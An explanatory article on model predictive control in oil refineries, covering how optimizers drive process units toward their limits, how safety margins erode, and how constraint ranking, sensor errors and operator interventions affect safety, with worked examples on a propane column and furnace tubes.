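# What decades of model predictive control in refineries show about optimizers and safety margins

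## What are a refinery's operating margins, and why might an optimizer use them up?

An oil refinery is a chain of process units that heat, separate or chemically convert streams of oil to make gasoline, diesel, jet fuel and chemical feedstock. The units run day and night, often for years between major shutdowns, so a small improvement in how one of them runs adds up over many barrels. Since the 1970s, refiners have left many adjustments to model predictive control (MPC), software that uses a model of the plant to predict how it will respond, chooses the best series of adjustments within limits, makes the first one and recalculates. Engineers at Shell had a version running by 1973 (Qin and Badgwell, 2003, *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*). The industry's broader term for control above the basic loops is advanced process control (APC), which in a refinery usually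 means MPC.

"Best" here mostly means most profitable, and the most profitable place to run a unit is often where several of its limits meet. Qin and Badgwell treat this as common knowledge in the industry. A controller that works well therefore brings the plant up to its limits and holds it there. Some of those limits only protect product quality, but others keep hot, pressurized oil from escaping. The worry is that software that steadily pushes a plant toward its limits will use up the margin that keeps it safe.

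### One column and the layers of control

In a distillation column that separates propane from butane, steam boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of perforated trays, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid, the reflux, runs back down and washes butane out of the rising vapour. More steam and reflux give a cleaner separation but raise the energy bill. Beyond a certain point, the vapour rises so fast that it holds liquid up on the trays and the column floods.

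Control engineers sort the column's variables by what the controller can do about them. A manipulated variable (MV) is one the controller may adjust, here the setpoints for steam flow and reflux flow. A controlled variable (CV) is one it must keep at a target or between limits, such as the amount of butane left in the propane or the pressure drop across the trays, which rises as flooding approaches. Disturbance variables, such as the feed rate from the unit upstream, affect the column, but the controller can't change them. If it can measure a disturbance, it can compensate before the product goes off specification, as AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016) explains. A limit is a number entered in the controller that an MV or CV should not pass.

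Suppose the specification allows 2.5 percent butane in the propane, and propane sells for more than butane. Butane that leaves with the propane, up to that limit, earns the higher price. If the impurity swings by a full point either way, sensible operators aim for 1.5 percent. A controller that shrinks the swing to 0.3 points lets them aim for 2.2 percent. The money comes mostly from moving the target, since smoother running earns little by itself. Jacques Richalet and his colleagues made this argument when they published the first MPC applications in the 1970s, and Qin and Badgwell call it the basic economic motivation for the technology. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, calls the remaining gap, 0.3 points here, the "backoff". A plant needs a backoff from any limit it must never cross, and that backoff can be expensive.

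MPC sits in the middle of a stack of control and planning layers. In Qin and Badgwell's scheme, the bottom layer consists of basic loops that act every second, each typically tying one measurement to one valve. MPC recalculates their setpoints about once a minute. Above it, real-time optimization (RTO) uses a detailed plant model to compute the most profitable steady operating point about once an hour, and site-wide planning runs daily. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should respond four to ten times more slowly than the one below. After four time constants, a simple loop has covered 98 percent of the distance to a new setpoint, so the layer above can treat the move as finished.

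Real plants don't match the diagram exactly. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides on the same hierarchy, puts managers, process engineers and operators in the upper layers alongside the software. It describes RTO as rarely used and MPC as established in refining and petrochemicals. In plants without RTO, people often do the economic optimization by hand.

What the economic layer minimizes is simple enough to write down. In Skogestad's notation it is

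J = p_F·F − p_P·P + p_Q·Q,

the cost of the feed, minus the value of the products, plus the cost of energy. The formula has no term for distance from a rupture. If two operating points earn the same and both lie inside the limits, they are equally good by this measure, even if one is five degrees from damage and the other fifty. Whatever safety the optimizer provides has to come in through the limits.

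### The values that protect one furnace tube

Many units begin with a fired heater, a furnace in which oil flows through steel tubes past open flames. Firing the heater harder often makes money, but the temperature of the tube metal is one of the limits on how hard it can be fired. Hot steel under pressure stretches very slowly until it splits, a process called creep. Lindblade, Ray and colleagues, ExxonMobil engineers writing in 2023, say creep is often the main way such tubes fail. They add that it can rupture a tube even within its design limits, because the damage depends on stress, temperature and time together.

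Several numbers protect such a tube. The values below are invented for illustration, and the division of duties varies from site to site.

| Value | Example | What happens there | Usual owner | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC limit | 610 °C | The controller stops raising the firing rate | Control engineer, with operators free to adjust within a range | At the console, in seconds |
| Alarm | 625 °C | An operator gets a warning and has to act | Operations | Through an alarm review |
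| Trip | 640 °C, if the heater has one | The safety instrumented system cuts the fuel | Safety and instrument engineers | Through a formal safety review, then a test |
| Relief setting | 35 bar | A valve opens and releases pressure | Pressure-equipment engineers | Through new calculations and workshop resetting |
| Design value | 650 °C at a stated pressure and life | Nothing visible; creep uses up the tube faster than planned | Mechanical engineers | Through a new engineering assessment |

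A safety instrumented system consists of separate sensors, logic and valves that shut equipment down at a trip value, whatever the controller does. But the series of protections has gaps for tube temperature. *Maximum Tube Temperature* (2022), a specialist's guide to fired heaters, considers a trip on high tube temperature excessive for most heaters and recommends an alarm set below the design temperature. Automatic shutdown then depends on other measurements, such as oil flow. The relief valve responds to pressure, so it doesn't protect a tube that overheats at normal pressure. If a tube overheats slowly, preventing damage may depend on one person noticing the alarm and turning the firing down.

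Emerson's *Operational Limits*, a guide from a vendor of control systems, uses "safety margin" for the range between the alarm and the point where the safety system acts, because that range gives the operator time to respond. If the tube heats by 3 °C a minute, an alarm at 625 °C leaves five minutes before a trip at 640 °C. If someone raises the alarm to 634 °C, perhaps because it kept going off, the operator has only two minutes, even though the trip and the design value have not changed.

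"Margin" has a wider meaning in what follows: the distance between where the plant runs and the point at which equipment is damaged or containment is lost. (Refiners also use the word for profit. When Lindblade and colleagues write of squeezing out additional margin, they mean money.)

The MPC limit is the easiest number in the table to change, and changing it tends to require the least paperwork. In *Process Control*, a handbook drawn mainly from oil and petrochemical work, King (2016) describes companies that require a signed permit to commission an APC application, but notes that many let engineers retune a controller without one. He reports that APC applications have caused many major upsets, so he disagrees with engineers who leave safety to the basic controls and assume that APC can only help.

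### Three ways to lose margin

Margin erosion is a lasting reduction in margin that nobody chose as a safety decision. People use the phrase for at least three different events, and the refinery evidence is hard to interpret without separating them. In *Going solid*, a paper about overfull hospitals, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) distinguish three things that can move: the operating point, the "marginal boundary" that an organization treats as acceptable, and the accident boundary itself.

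**The plant runs closer to an unchanged limit.** Before MPC, the operators kept the tube at 595 °C on average. With MPC it sits at 608 °C, just under the 610 °C limit. Taking the design value as a stand-in for the damage point, the margin has shrunk from 55 degrees to 42. The refinery paid for this change, and nobody broke a rule, but the extra 13 degrees make the tube age more than twice as fast by the Larson-Miller parameter, one of the two common creep methods that Lindblade and colleagues name. It combines absolute temperature T and hours to rupture t as T(C + log t), with C usually about 20 for such steels. By that formula, a tube that would last 200,000 hours at 608 °C would last roughly 480,000 at 595 °C. Whoever chose 610 °C may have assumed that the plant would reach it only now and then. If so, the limit gives less protection than intended when a controller holds the tube near it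 all year.

**Someone raises the limit.** If the new limit is 620 °C and the plant settles at 618 °C, the margin falls to 32 degrees. Lindblade and colleagues describe a legitimate case of this. If calculations show that the tubes will wear out between the next two shutdowns anyway, a refinery can run them hotter and replace them at the first, or run them cooler and make them last until the second. This doesn't meet the definition of erosion, because the refinery is making a decision about risk based on a creep calculation.

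The troubling way to use up a margin is in steps too small to examine. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces an example from aviation that involved no optimizer. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer of the DC-9 told airlines to grease a critical screw in the tail every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 Alaska Airlines was greasing it every 700 hours, and it later extended the interval to 1,000, 1,200, 1,600 and, in 1996, about 2,550 hours. Each extension was a modest change from the last, and each went through the proper committees. In 2000 the screw assembly failed and Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific.

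**The true limit can change while the limits entered in the controller stay the same.** Corrosion thins the tube wall, which raises the stress in the remaining metal, and a tube that could once stand 650 °C can now stand perhaps 635 °C. The margin is then down to 17 degrees. Coke, the hard carbon that hot oil leaves on the inside of the tube, makes the metal hotter. *Maximum Tube Temperature* gives the standard formula for metal temperature, which is the oil temperature plus the rises across the oil film, the fouling layer and the tube wall. With illustrative values of 430 °C for the oil, 70 °C for the film and 15 °C for the wall, a clean tube runs at 515 °C. A coke layer that adds 80 °C brings it to 595 °C at the same oil temperature. If the limit is on metal temperature, the controller will respond to coke by firing less. But if the limit is on the oil's outlet temperature, coke lowers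 the safe value without changing the entered one. A change of feed can have the same effect by depositing coke faster.

The guide recommends at least one thermocouple for each pass (a parallel run of tubes through the furnace), but a flame touching a neighbouring tube can create a hot spot where there is no sensor. Inspectioneering, a trade publisher on equipment inspection, advises engineers to redo the remaining-life assessment whenever readings consistently approach the limit, which may be all the time under MPC.

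The three losses are also detected differently. Plant data show the operating point creeping up, and a log of changes, if anyone keeps one, shows who moved a limit. A drop in the true limit may go unnoticed until an inspector measures the thickness of the wall.

### Rasmussen's argument about drift

Jens Rasmussen, who worked for decades on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave the classic account of how margins shrink without anyone choosing it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) argues that procedures and targets never settle exactly how people do their work, so people try small variations, which Rasmussen likens to the random motion of molecules in a gas. These variations would have no overall direction on their own, but management presses for lower costs and workers discover which methods take less effort. Together, these pressures move work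 away from financial failure and overwork and toward the boundary of safe performance, even though each adaptation is local and reasonable.

Safety equipment can hide this movement. A plant with several independent defences keeps running normally when one of them fails or someone disables it, so the loss goes unnoticed. Emerson's advice to report every bypass of an interlock addresses this problem. How close one team is to an accident comes to depend on what other departments have done to their defences, which the team cannot see. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences tend to decay under steady cost pressure, until some ordinary variation in somebody's work sets off an accident. Without that variation, something else would eventually have set it off.

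His evidence is thinner than the argument's fame might suggest. He cites court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and attributes the disasters to migration under cost pressure. Because all his cases are accidents, they cannot show how many organizations felt the same pressure and did not migrate.

The conference paper *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned his account into a computer simulation, and the simulated organization drifted as he had described. This shows that his account is coherent and that the pressures he named are enough to produce drift. It doesn't show that any actual refinery drifts, or how fast. That requires measurement, which is difficult in some fields. Krasnovsky (2026) points out in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* that many of the useful signals in software systems are shares of a whole, so a harmless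 trade-off can look like growing risk. These systems also change so often that a fixed measuring scheme becomes outdated before the rare failure occurs. A furnace is easier to measure because its temperature is in degrees, its limits are numbers, and the same furnace may be in use for decades.

An MPC controller fits part of Rasmussen's picture very well. Once every CV is within its limits, the controller uses its remaining freedom to follow a cost gradient. It has no effort gradient, since software does not get tired. It can also move as far in hours as a workforce might in years.

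The larger difference is that people in Rasmussen's account wear away a boundary by working across it, while a conventional MPC controller cannot change its own limits and, in normal operation, stops at the ones someone entered. But the controller does not preserve margins that were never entered. An operator who distrusts a thermocouple may stay ten degrees inside a limit for years without writing that down, and the controller will use up those ten degrees on its first day. An optimizer therefore probably uses up unwritten margin quickly and leaves written margin alone until a person changes it.

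The people who can change the optimizer's limits still work under the pressures Rasmussen described, and the optimizer may increase those pressures. Dekker observes that savings are easy to measure, while the safety given up for them is not. An optimization of this kind can calculate the value of relaxing each binding limit, for example in dollars a day per extra degree, but it doesn't calculate the cost of the lost margin. Planners' limits can also come under pressure. King calls the constraints that planning departments use conservative, and wants planners to recognize that the plant can exceed some of them when required. He may well be right about most of them, but accepting such exceptions is also how limits start to loosen.

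Rasmussen's own remedy is surprisingly favourable to the optimizer. He doubted that wider margins help, because people adapt and use them up, much as the refinery in the propane example used steadier control to set a tighter target. He preferred to make the boundaries explicit and visible, and thought that operating close to known boundaries might be safer than demanding large margins that decay unpredictably under pressure. MPC makes explicit the boundaries in its table of limits. Cook and Rasmussen describe systems that run near the edge and stay out of trouble by keeping their movements small, as a well-tuned column does. They caution that the true boundary's position is uncertain and that only accidents reveal it unambiguously. A refinery can use creep calculations and wall measurements to estimate the boundary better than a hospital can, but the estimates are still uncertain.

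Taking comfort from refineries requires two inferences. One is that the record of MPC shows an optimizer's pull toward limits is manageable. Establishing that would take more than a shortage of famous disasters. It would take evidence that limits stayed the same or changed for reasons someone had examined, that someone tracked the true limits as equipment aged, and that the controllers were really free to push toward them, since a controller that operators have tightly restricted provides little evidence about optimizers.

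The other inference is from refineries to controllers that learn. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how a learned function could supply setpoints in place of RTO, or replace the MPC controller itself. In reinforcement learning, where software improves by trial and reward, such a function is called a policy, and it turns plant measurements into control actions. Putting a policy in the MPC layer can leave the alarms, trips and relief valves unchanged. But it replaces the layer where the limits were numbers that an engineer could read and change, and that the calculation treated as constraints. The refineries' experience is therefore reassuring about learned controllers only to the extent that the refineries' safety came from the parts that remain.

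## How does a predictive controller decide how close to a limit to run?

An MPC controller adds no safety margin to the limits people enter. Minute by minute, it calculates which limits are worth running against, how fast to approach them, and which to violate when it cannot meet them all.

Qin and Badgwell rank the general aims of a predictive controller, and preventing violations of limits comes first, ahead of profit. The second aim is to bring the controlled variables to their best steady values, and the third is to use any remaining freedom to do the same for the manipulated variables. The fourth is to avoid violent moves, and the fifth is to control as much of the plant as possible when instruments fail. Vendors express these priorities mathematically in different ways, and the differences matter most when something has gone wrong.

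### One pass through the calculation

Now the propane column's controller sets the feed rate, f, as well as the heat supplied at the bottom, q. Each is measured in convenient units above the lowest rate allowed. In this invented column, one more unit of feed eventually adds 2 units to the pressure drop and 1 to the impurity. One more unit of heat adds 1 to the pressure drop and takes 1 off the impurity.

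Engineers call these four figures gains and usually get them from a plant test. In the tests Qin and Badgwell describe, running around the clock for 5 to 15 days, engineers step each MV 8 to 15 times, then fit a model to the response.

The controller starts each pass by reading the current values. Every measurement has a status flag that shows whether the sensor is working, and every MV has one that shows whether the valve or basic loop beneath it can still respond.

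The controller then corrects its prediction. The model has been running alongside the plant, so it has a predicted value for the present moment to set against the measured one:

b = y_measured − y_predicted

The controller adds this error, b, to every later prediction. Garcia and Morshedi (1986), in *Quadratic Programming Solution of Dynamic Matrix Control (QDMC)*, a paper from Shell, build each projected value from three parts:

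future y = effect of past moves + effect of planned moves + b

If the model predicted a pressure drop of 8.0 and the sensor reads 8.4, the controller adds 0.4 to all later predictions. This correction combines all sources of error, whether an unmeasured disturbance, a wrong gain or a faulty sensor, and treats their total as constant. Better methods exist, but only two of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey used one. *MPC*, a review of industrial practice by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, found the simple correction still in wide use about a decade later.

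Next, the controller determines which variables it can use. It leaves out a CV if the measurement is bad or an operator has switched off its control. If a valve is already wide open, the matching MV may move only in the closing direction. If someone has taken over a basic loop by hand, the controller treats its MV as a disturbance. The set of usable variables can therefore change from one minute to the next. The controller can use any MVs beyond the number of CVs it must hold to increase profit, but if it has fewer MVs than CVs, it cannot hold them all.

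The software also checks for pairs of CVs that respond to the MVs in almost the same way, such as the temperatures on neighbouring trays. Controlling the two independently would take huge MV moves to make tiny corrections. Depending on the software product, it drops one CV, treats the two as a weighted average, or damps the moves.

Now it can solve the economic problem. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, set out the version that is widespread in refineries, a linear program:

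minimize c·ΔMV

subject to CV_low ≤ CV_steady + G·ΔMV ≤ CV_high

and MV_low ≤ MV + ΔMV ≤ MV_high

Here ΔMV is the list of changes to the MVs, and c is the cost per unit of each change, negative if the change makes money. CV_steady is where the CVs will settle without further moves, and G is the table of gains. The solution is a set of steady targets.

A second optimization finds a path to those targets. Qin and Badgwell give an objective that approximately describes all the products they surveyed. In simplified notation it is

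J = Σ [Q·(CV − CV target)² + T·(excess over limit)²] + Σ [R·(MV − MV target)² + S·(MV move)²]

The first sum runs over the future intervals the controller predicts, and the second over the moves it plans. Engineers choose the weights Q, T, R and S. A large T penalizes limit violations heavily, while a large S makes the controller gentle and slow. In a furnace application that Garcia and Morshedi describe, the controller predicted 30 half-minute intervals ahead and planned three moves for each of three fuel pressures.

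The controller carries out only the first move in its plan. If the plan is to raise feed by 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.2, the controller raises it by 0.5, takes new readings, and plans again. It can therefore correct an error in the plan before the error has had long to grow, as long as the readings are right.

### Where the optimum falls

In the example, each unit of feed earns 100 and each unit of heat costs 20. The pressure drop has room for 10 units, the impurity has room for 2, and the heat can go no higher than 5. The economic problem is then

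maximize 100f − 20q

subject to 2f + q ≤ 10 (pressure drop), f − q ≤ 2 (impurity), q ≤ 5, and f and q at least 0.

With no extra heat, the impurity limit stops the feed at f = 2, for a profit of 200. Each unit of heat costs 20 but allows another unit of feed, worth 100, under the impurity limit. So it pays to keep adding both until the pressure drop reaches its limit of 10, at f = 4 and q = 2. The profit is then 400 − 40 = 360. The impurity and pressure-drop limits are both active, and the heat is still 3 units below its limit.

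When a linear program has a single best answer, that answer is always at a corner of the permitted region, where limits meet. Siang and O'Connor point out that the number of controlled variables (CVs) held at their limits equals the number of manipulated variables (MVs) still free to move. A controller with twenty free MVs will therefore hold twenty CVs at their limits.

If fouling in the column cuts the pressure-drop allowance to 7, the best point moves to f = 3 and q = 1, and profit falls to 280. Losing those 3 units of allowance lowers profit by 80, or about 26.7 per unit. Economists call the gain from relaxing a limit by one unit its shadow price, and commercial controllers display it for each active limit. The impurity limit has a higher shadow price, about 46.7, because relaxing it by one unit allows a third of a unit more feed and saves two thirds of a unit of heat. The heat limit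 has a shadow price of zero because the best point does not reach it.

Most controlled variables only need to stay within a range. When one is in the middle of its range, the controller can adjust the manipulated variables to increase profit. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of the Extended Infinite Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2024) describes a range-based method that Petrobras has built into its own control software and uses in many units of Brazil's main refineries.

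A little noise can make the optimum jump from one corner to another. Engineers can filter the measurements or slow the optimizer down, but then it also reacts more slowly to real disturbances. Several of the surveyed products instead used a quadratic program for the economic step. Its objective includes squared terms, so the best point may lie some way inside the limits, and the targets move around less. The vendor's choice between a linear and a quadratic program can therefore affect how close a plant runs to its limits.

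### How limits got into the mathematics

Computers were choosing economic operating points before MPC existed. Nikolaou, in *Model Predictive Controllers*, traces the practice to the late 1950s and cites a Texaco refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, where a computer control system went online in March 1959. Those early optimizers ran every few hours and used steady-state models. Controllers based on the optimal-control theory of the 1960s could act much faster and worked well in aerospace, but they generally could not account for limits, which nearly ruled them out for refineries. Nikolaou thinks the 1973 energy crisis must have been a major reason why refineries had to run near their limits, and argues that MPC caught on because it handled limits explicitly when other methods did not.

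The earliest versions handled limits rather awkwardly. Shell's method, dynamic matrix control (DMC), chose the moves that minimized the sum of squared distances between the predicted CVs and their targets. A computer of the time could solve this ordinary least-squares problem with one stored matrix, but ordinary least squares cannot impose a limit on a variable. On catalytic crackers, the units that break heavy oil into gasoline, Shell's engineers worked around this by having the program add an equation that pushed a predicted MV back when it came close to its limit. Shell's patent, *Dynamic matrix control method* (Cutler, Prett and Ramaker, 1982), also covers both fixed limits and limits that vary with time.

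An added equation of this kind adds another squared error to the sum, and the solution trades it off against the others. Garcia and Morshedi write that Shell kept meeting applications that needed tighter control of constraints. They responded with QDMC, which kept the least-squares objective but wrote the limits as inequalities. This makes the problem a quadratic program, and when the plant model is linear, standard software can reliably find the best solution.

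One test of QDMC used a pyrolysis furnace, which cracks hydrocarbons with heat. The temperature target was raised by 3 °F in one zone and lowered by 3 °F in another. QDMC held one of the fuel pressures at its upper limit, and the temperatures did not all reach their targets until someone raised that limit. A least-squares controller might have gone slightly over the limit to get slightly closer to the targets.

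That test involved a limit on an MV, which is the easy case because a controller sets its MVs and can always keep them in range. It can't always keep a CV within its limit, because a large enough disturbance may push the CV over whatever the controller does. Most of the limits that protect equipment, such as those on tube temperature or pressure drop, are CV limits.

Enforcing CV limits at every moment can do harm. Some processes initially respond in the wrong direction, so preventing any violation in the next minute or two may require severe moves. QDMC therefore enforced CV limits only over a window that began a few intervals ahead. *Robust Stability of SISO Quadratic Dynamic Matrix Control with Hard Output Constraints* shows that hard CV limits can destabilize a control loop that is stable without them.

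Most vendors settled on soft CV limits for the path calculation, which penalize a crossing but allow it. Badgwell and Qin (2002), in *Industrial Model Predictive Control*, report that AspenTech's DMC-plus and Honeywell's RMPCT, the main products of the two vendors with the most refinery applications, considered hard CV limits only when choosing the steady target. Such a controller may aim for a point inside every limit and still cross one briefly on the way.

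### When two limits conflict

QDMC did not resolve what to do when no set of moves satisfies all the inequalities, which leaves the quadratic program without a solution. Qin and Badgwell list this among the practical problems that led to the next generation of products.

The example column can easily get into this state. Suppose the unit upstream fixes the feed at 4.5, and extra butane in the feed adds 0.5 to the impurity. The pressure drop is now 9 + q, so staying within 10 requires q ≤ 1. The impurity is 5 − q, so staying within 2 requires q ≥ 3.

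If both limits are soft and carry equal weight, the controller minimizes (q − 1)² + (3 − q)². The minimum is at q = 2, which violates each limit by 1. Engineers can put more weight on the pressure-drop limit, but no finite weight brings its violation to zero.

| Method | Heat, q | Pressure drop over by | Impurity over by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pressure drop weighted 9 to 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
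| Pressure drop weighted 99 to 1 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Pressure drop ranked first | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Impurity ranked first | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With two limits, a weight of 99 would be good enough. But a single objective also has to balance limit violations against missed targets and the size of the moves, and the variables come in different units. Someone has to decide how many degrees of temperature are worth a tenth of a percent of butane, and then keep hundreds of such judgements consistent. According to Statoil's slides from 2012, model predictive control and real-time optimization at its Mongstad refinery in Norway covered 190 manipulated variables and 370 controlled variables.

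Constraint ranking replaces the weights with an order of priority. In the late 1980s, the American firm Setpoint released a controller called IDCOM-M, and the French firm Adersa had a nearly identical one called HIECON. Engineers ranked the hard limits in advance, and if the controller could not meet them all, it dropped the least important ones until it could meet the rest. With pressure drop ranked first, the column goes to q = 1. The propane then exceeds its impurity limit by 2 units, which costs money, but a refinery can usually reprocess it.

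These controllers also stopped combining CV errors and MV targets in one objective. They dealt with the CVs first, then moved the MVs toward their economic targets only if degrees of freedom remained. HIECON added a constraint to the second step that kept the CV results of the first step unchanged, so it could no longer accept a slightly larger CV violation in exchange for profit from the MVs.

Ranking also helps when instruments fail. In a simulation that Qin and Badgwell summarize, IDCOM-M ran the regenerator of a catalytic cracker, the vessel that burns coke off the catalyst. The oxygen analyser failed, leaving the software to control two temperatures that respond to the MVs in nearly the same way. Following a preset priority, it kept controlling the flue-gas temperature and stopped controlling the bed temperature. With that check turned off, the same failure led to erratic moves.

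AspenTech bought both Setpoint and DMC Corporation in 1996 and merged their technologies into DMC-plus. DMC-plus optimizes the highest-ranked CVs first and fixes their predicted future before it moves to the next rank, so improving a lower-ranked CV never worsens a higher-ranked one. Engineers can give several CVs the same rank to spread an error among them.

Users liked having an explicit order of priority. In *Model-predictive control and real-time optimization of a cat cracker unit* (1997), Strand and Veland, who put IDCOM on the Mongstad cracker, call its priority hierarchy the controller's most attractive feature. In 2025, Siang and O'Connor still assume that conflicting limits are handled by ranking the controlled variables.

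The order is a human judgement, though, and the algorithm doesn't check it. The last row of the table is as valid mathematically as the one above it. If someone ranks impurity first because off-specification product has been causing complaints, the controller will push the pressure drop 2 units over its limit whenever the two limits conflict.

A controller can also shut itself off. DMC-plus did this if it lost a measurement that engineers had marked as critical, or if its planned path ended too far from the steady-state target. The basic control loops and the operators then have to run the plant without it, possibly at a difficult moment.

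### Errors that ranking cannot catch

Ranking uses the controller's internal numbers, which can be wrong about the plant. The fouled column, with its allowance of 7, was running correctly at f = 3 and q = 1. If the pressure-drop sensor drifts until it reads 3 units low, the controller calculates an allowance of 10, although the true allowance is still 7. The controller then raises the feed to 4 and the heat to 2, and the column runs 3 units past its true limit.

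The operator's screen shows the pressure drop exactly at its limit, with no violation. Giving that limit top priority makes no difference, because the controller has no conflict to resolve. The trouble comes from the correction step, which protects the plant from a poor model but also brings the sensor's error into the calculation. When a reading is 3 units below the prediction, the controller sets b = −3 and adds it to every later prediction, as though the column itself had changed.

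The error also raises profit from 280 to 360, until the column floods. If the sensor had drifted 3 units high instead, the controller would have cut back to f = 2 and q = 0, for a profit of 200. Siang and O'Connor give "why is the LP cutting feed rate?" as a typical question from plant staff, where LP means the linear program. Staff will probably ask that question sooner or later if a sensor error lowers profit, but they may not ask any if it raises profit.

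Qin and Badgwell found, using data that vendors supplied from 1999 onward, that most predictive control products detected a sensor fault only when the sensor failed completely and its reading went outside preset bounds. The products generally did not detect a significant bias or a slow drift within the normal range.

DMC-plus and RMPCT responded best when a sensor failed outright, which was the failure people were most likely to notice anyway. If the sensor measured a less important controlled variable, both products replaced the reading with the model's prediction and kept running, though RMPCT dropped the variable if the fault lasted too long. If the variable was critical, both products switched off immediately.

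The linear program that Siang and O'Connor describe takes the CV values as given, so any test for bias has to happen outside it. A safety instrumented system with its own sensor would still act on the true pressure drop, which is a good reason not to have it share a sensor with the controller.

Leaving a limit out does even more damage. If nobody enters the pressure-drop limit in the original problem, the best point moves to f = 7 and q = 5, where impurity and heat are at their limits and the profit is 600. The pressure drop there is 19, nearly twice what the column can take, and the controller again shows no violation.

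Valve positions are easier to overlook than the pressure drop on a column known to flood. Darby and colleagues explain that when a valve is fully open or fully closed, its basic loop can no longer control anything, and the model becomes wrong for every CV that depends on that loop. The remedy is to include the valve's position as a CV with its own range. Garcia and Morshedi likewise have a separate class of "associated variables", which the controller must keep within bounds but does not steer.

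In both cases, an engineer has to think of the variable beforehand. Simulation before start-up tests only the limits that someone entered, and it tests those only in part, since twenty limits that can each be active or inactive make more than a million combinations.

The effect of wrong gains is harder to work out, because feedback corrects part of the error. Suppose a unit of feed really adds 2.5 to the pressure drop, but the model uses 2. At f = 3 and q = 1, the true pressure drop is 8.5 and the model predicts 7. The correction adds the missing 1.5, and the next target is f = 3.5 and q = 1.5. The true pressure drop there is 10.25, slightly over the limit of 10. The next correction brings it down to about 9.96, and after a few more rounds the column settles at its true limit, so the wrong gain causes little more than a small overshoot.

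Feedback helps much less when the model is wrong about the effect of a move. Suppose a unit of heat lowers the impurity by only 0.1, instead of the 1 in the model. Adding heat to make room for more feed then loses money, since each unit of heat costs 20 and makes room for only 10 worth of feed. The most profitable operating point is f = 2 and q = 0, with a profit of 200 and a pressure drop of 4.

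The controller doesn't find that point. Each correction shifts the predicted impurity to match the sensor but leaves the gain unchanged, so the controller still predicts at every pass that adding heat will raise profit. The column ends up at f = 2.5 and q = 5, with a profit of 150 and the pressure drop at its limit of 10. The controller has used 6 units of pressure-drop allowance and reduced profit by 50.

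Siang and O'Connor name inconsistent gains as one of three main reasons controllers behave in ways that lead staff to override them. Darby and colleagues warn that tuning cannot make up for a poor model. Qin and Badgwell found that around 2000 there was no established method for telling whether a model had deteriorated since start-up, and Honeywell was then the only vendor whose design method took uncertainty in the gains into account.

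### What an engineer can check

The limits, ranks, prices and gains in such a controller are all written down as numbers. An engineer who wants to know why the column is running at f = 4 and q = 2 can redo the calculation on paper, or change a limit in a copy of the problem and see the effect without touching the plant. The engineer can also use these numbers to find some of the errors, by comparing the controller's limits with a list of what can damage the column to spot a missing one, or by moving the MV and watching the response to test a doubtful gain. A biased sensor does not show up in the limits, ranks or gains, so finding it takes a second instrument or a calculation from other measurements.

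This is much harder at full scale. One industrial controller that Siang and O'Connor studied has 30 MVs and 63 CVs, which means up to 1,890 gains and 186 upper and lower limits. They describe the linear program as a white box, but say that explaining its solutions is an important open problem for large controllers. Staff who want to know why the feed is falling often have to search through large static tables, and if they can't find a satisfactory answer, they may switch off the whole controller.

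They propose splitting each shadow price into contributions from each MV, and matching each active CV limit with the one MV that mainly serves it. In the example column, the pressure-drop price of 26.7 is 33.3 from extra feed minus 6.7 for extra heat. The impurity price of 46.7 is 33.3 from extra feed plus 13.3 from saved heat. Both limits match best with feed, but each MV can have only one partner. The best overall assignment pairs feed with pressure drop and heat with impurity, as a column engineer probably would have.

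Siang and O'Connor applied the method to 200 days of minute-by-minute data from the large controller. One MV was paired with the same CV, at that CV's upper limit, 99.4 percent of the time. Another MV was at its own lower limit 96.5 percent of the time, so it wasn't controlling any CV then. One pairing occurred in only 0.001 percent of the record, or about three minutes. They concede that there is no agreed standard for correct pairings, so an engineer who knows what the controller was meant to do still has to judge them. On a distillation column, the steam at the bottom is normally paired with product purity. If it is suddenly paired with the pressure drop instead, the column may be close to flooding, and the operators can see from the new pairing why the controller is cutting the steam.

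## What do operators do with the limits and the off switch?

Operators don't have to accept the controller's answer, and on most sites they make the final decision about whether it runs. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, by Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, connects this to a tradition in the process industries of giving operators a lot of freedom to run the plant. Engineers therefore usually install MPC above the basic control loops, so that operators can turn it off and those loops still control flows, temperatures and pressures.

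### What each intervention does

In most plants, operators can change the limits on manipulated and controlled variables (MVs and CVs), drop any variable that isn't critical, and switch the whole controller on or off, according to Howard Boder's *Switching off*. Boder, a control consultant with 39 years' experience, wrote the article to explain why operators turn off controllers that worked when engineers first installed them.

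These interventions affect safety very differently, as the propane column shows. Its controller normally settles at a feed of 4 and a heat of 2, where the pressure drop and the impurity are both at their limits.

| What the operator does | Feed | Heat | Pressure drop (limit 10) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 10 | 360 |
| Caps the heat at 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 280 |
| Raises the minimum heat to 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 220 |
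| Drops the pressure-drop variable | 7 | 5 | 19 | 600, until the column floods |
| Switches the controller off | 4 | 2 | 10, until someone moves the column | 360, likewise |

Only the cap on heat moves the column away from flooding. Raising the minimum heat, as an operator might after a run of impure propane, loses more profit and doesn't move the column away from flooding, because heat adds to the pressure drop. It can even do harm if the operator also sets a minimum feed of 4, because the controller then keeps to both minimums, which are hard MV limits, and lets the pressure drop rise to 12, past its soft limit.

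Removing the pressure-drop variable from the controller is the most dangerous choice, because it has the same effect as never entering the limit, so plants have good reason to mark such variables as critical. If operators switch the controller off, the basic loops normally hold the last setpoints they received, and the column at first stays where the optimizer left it.

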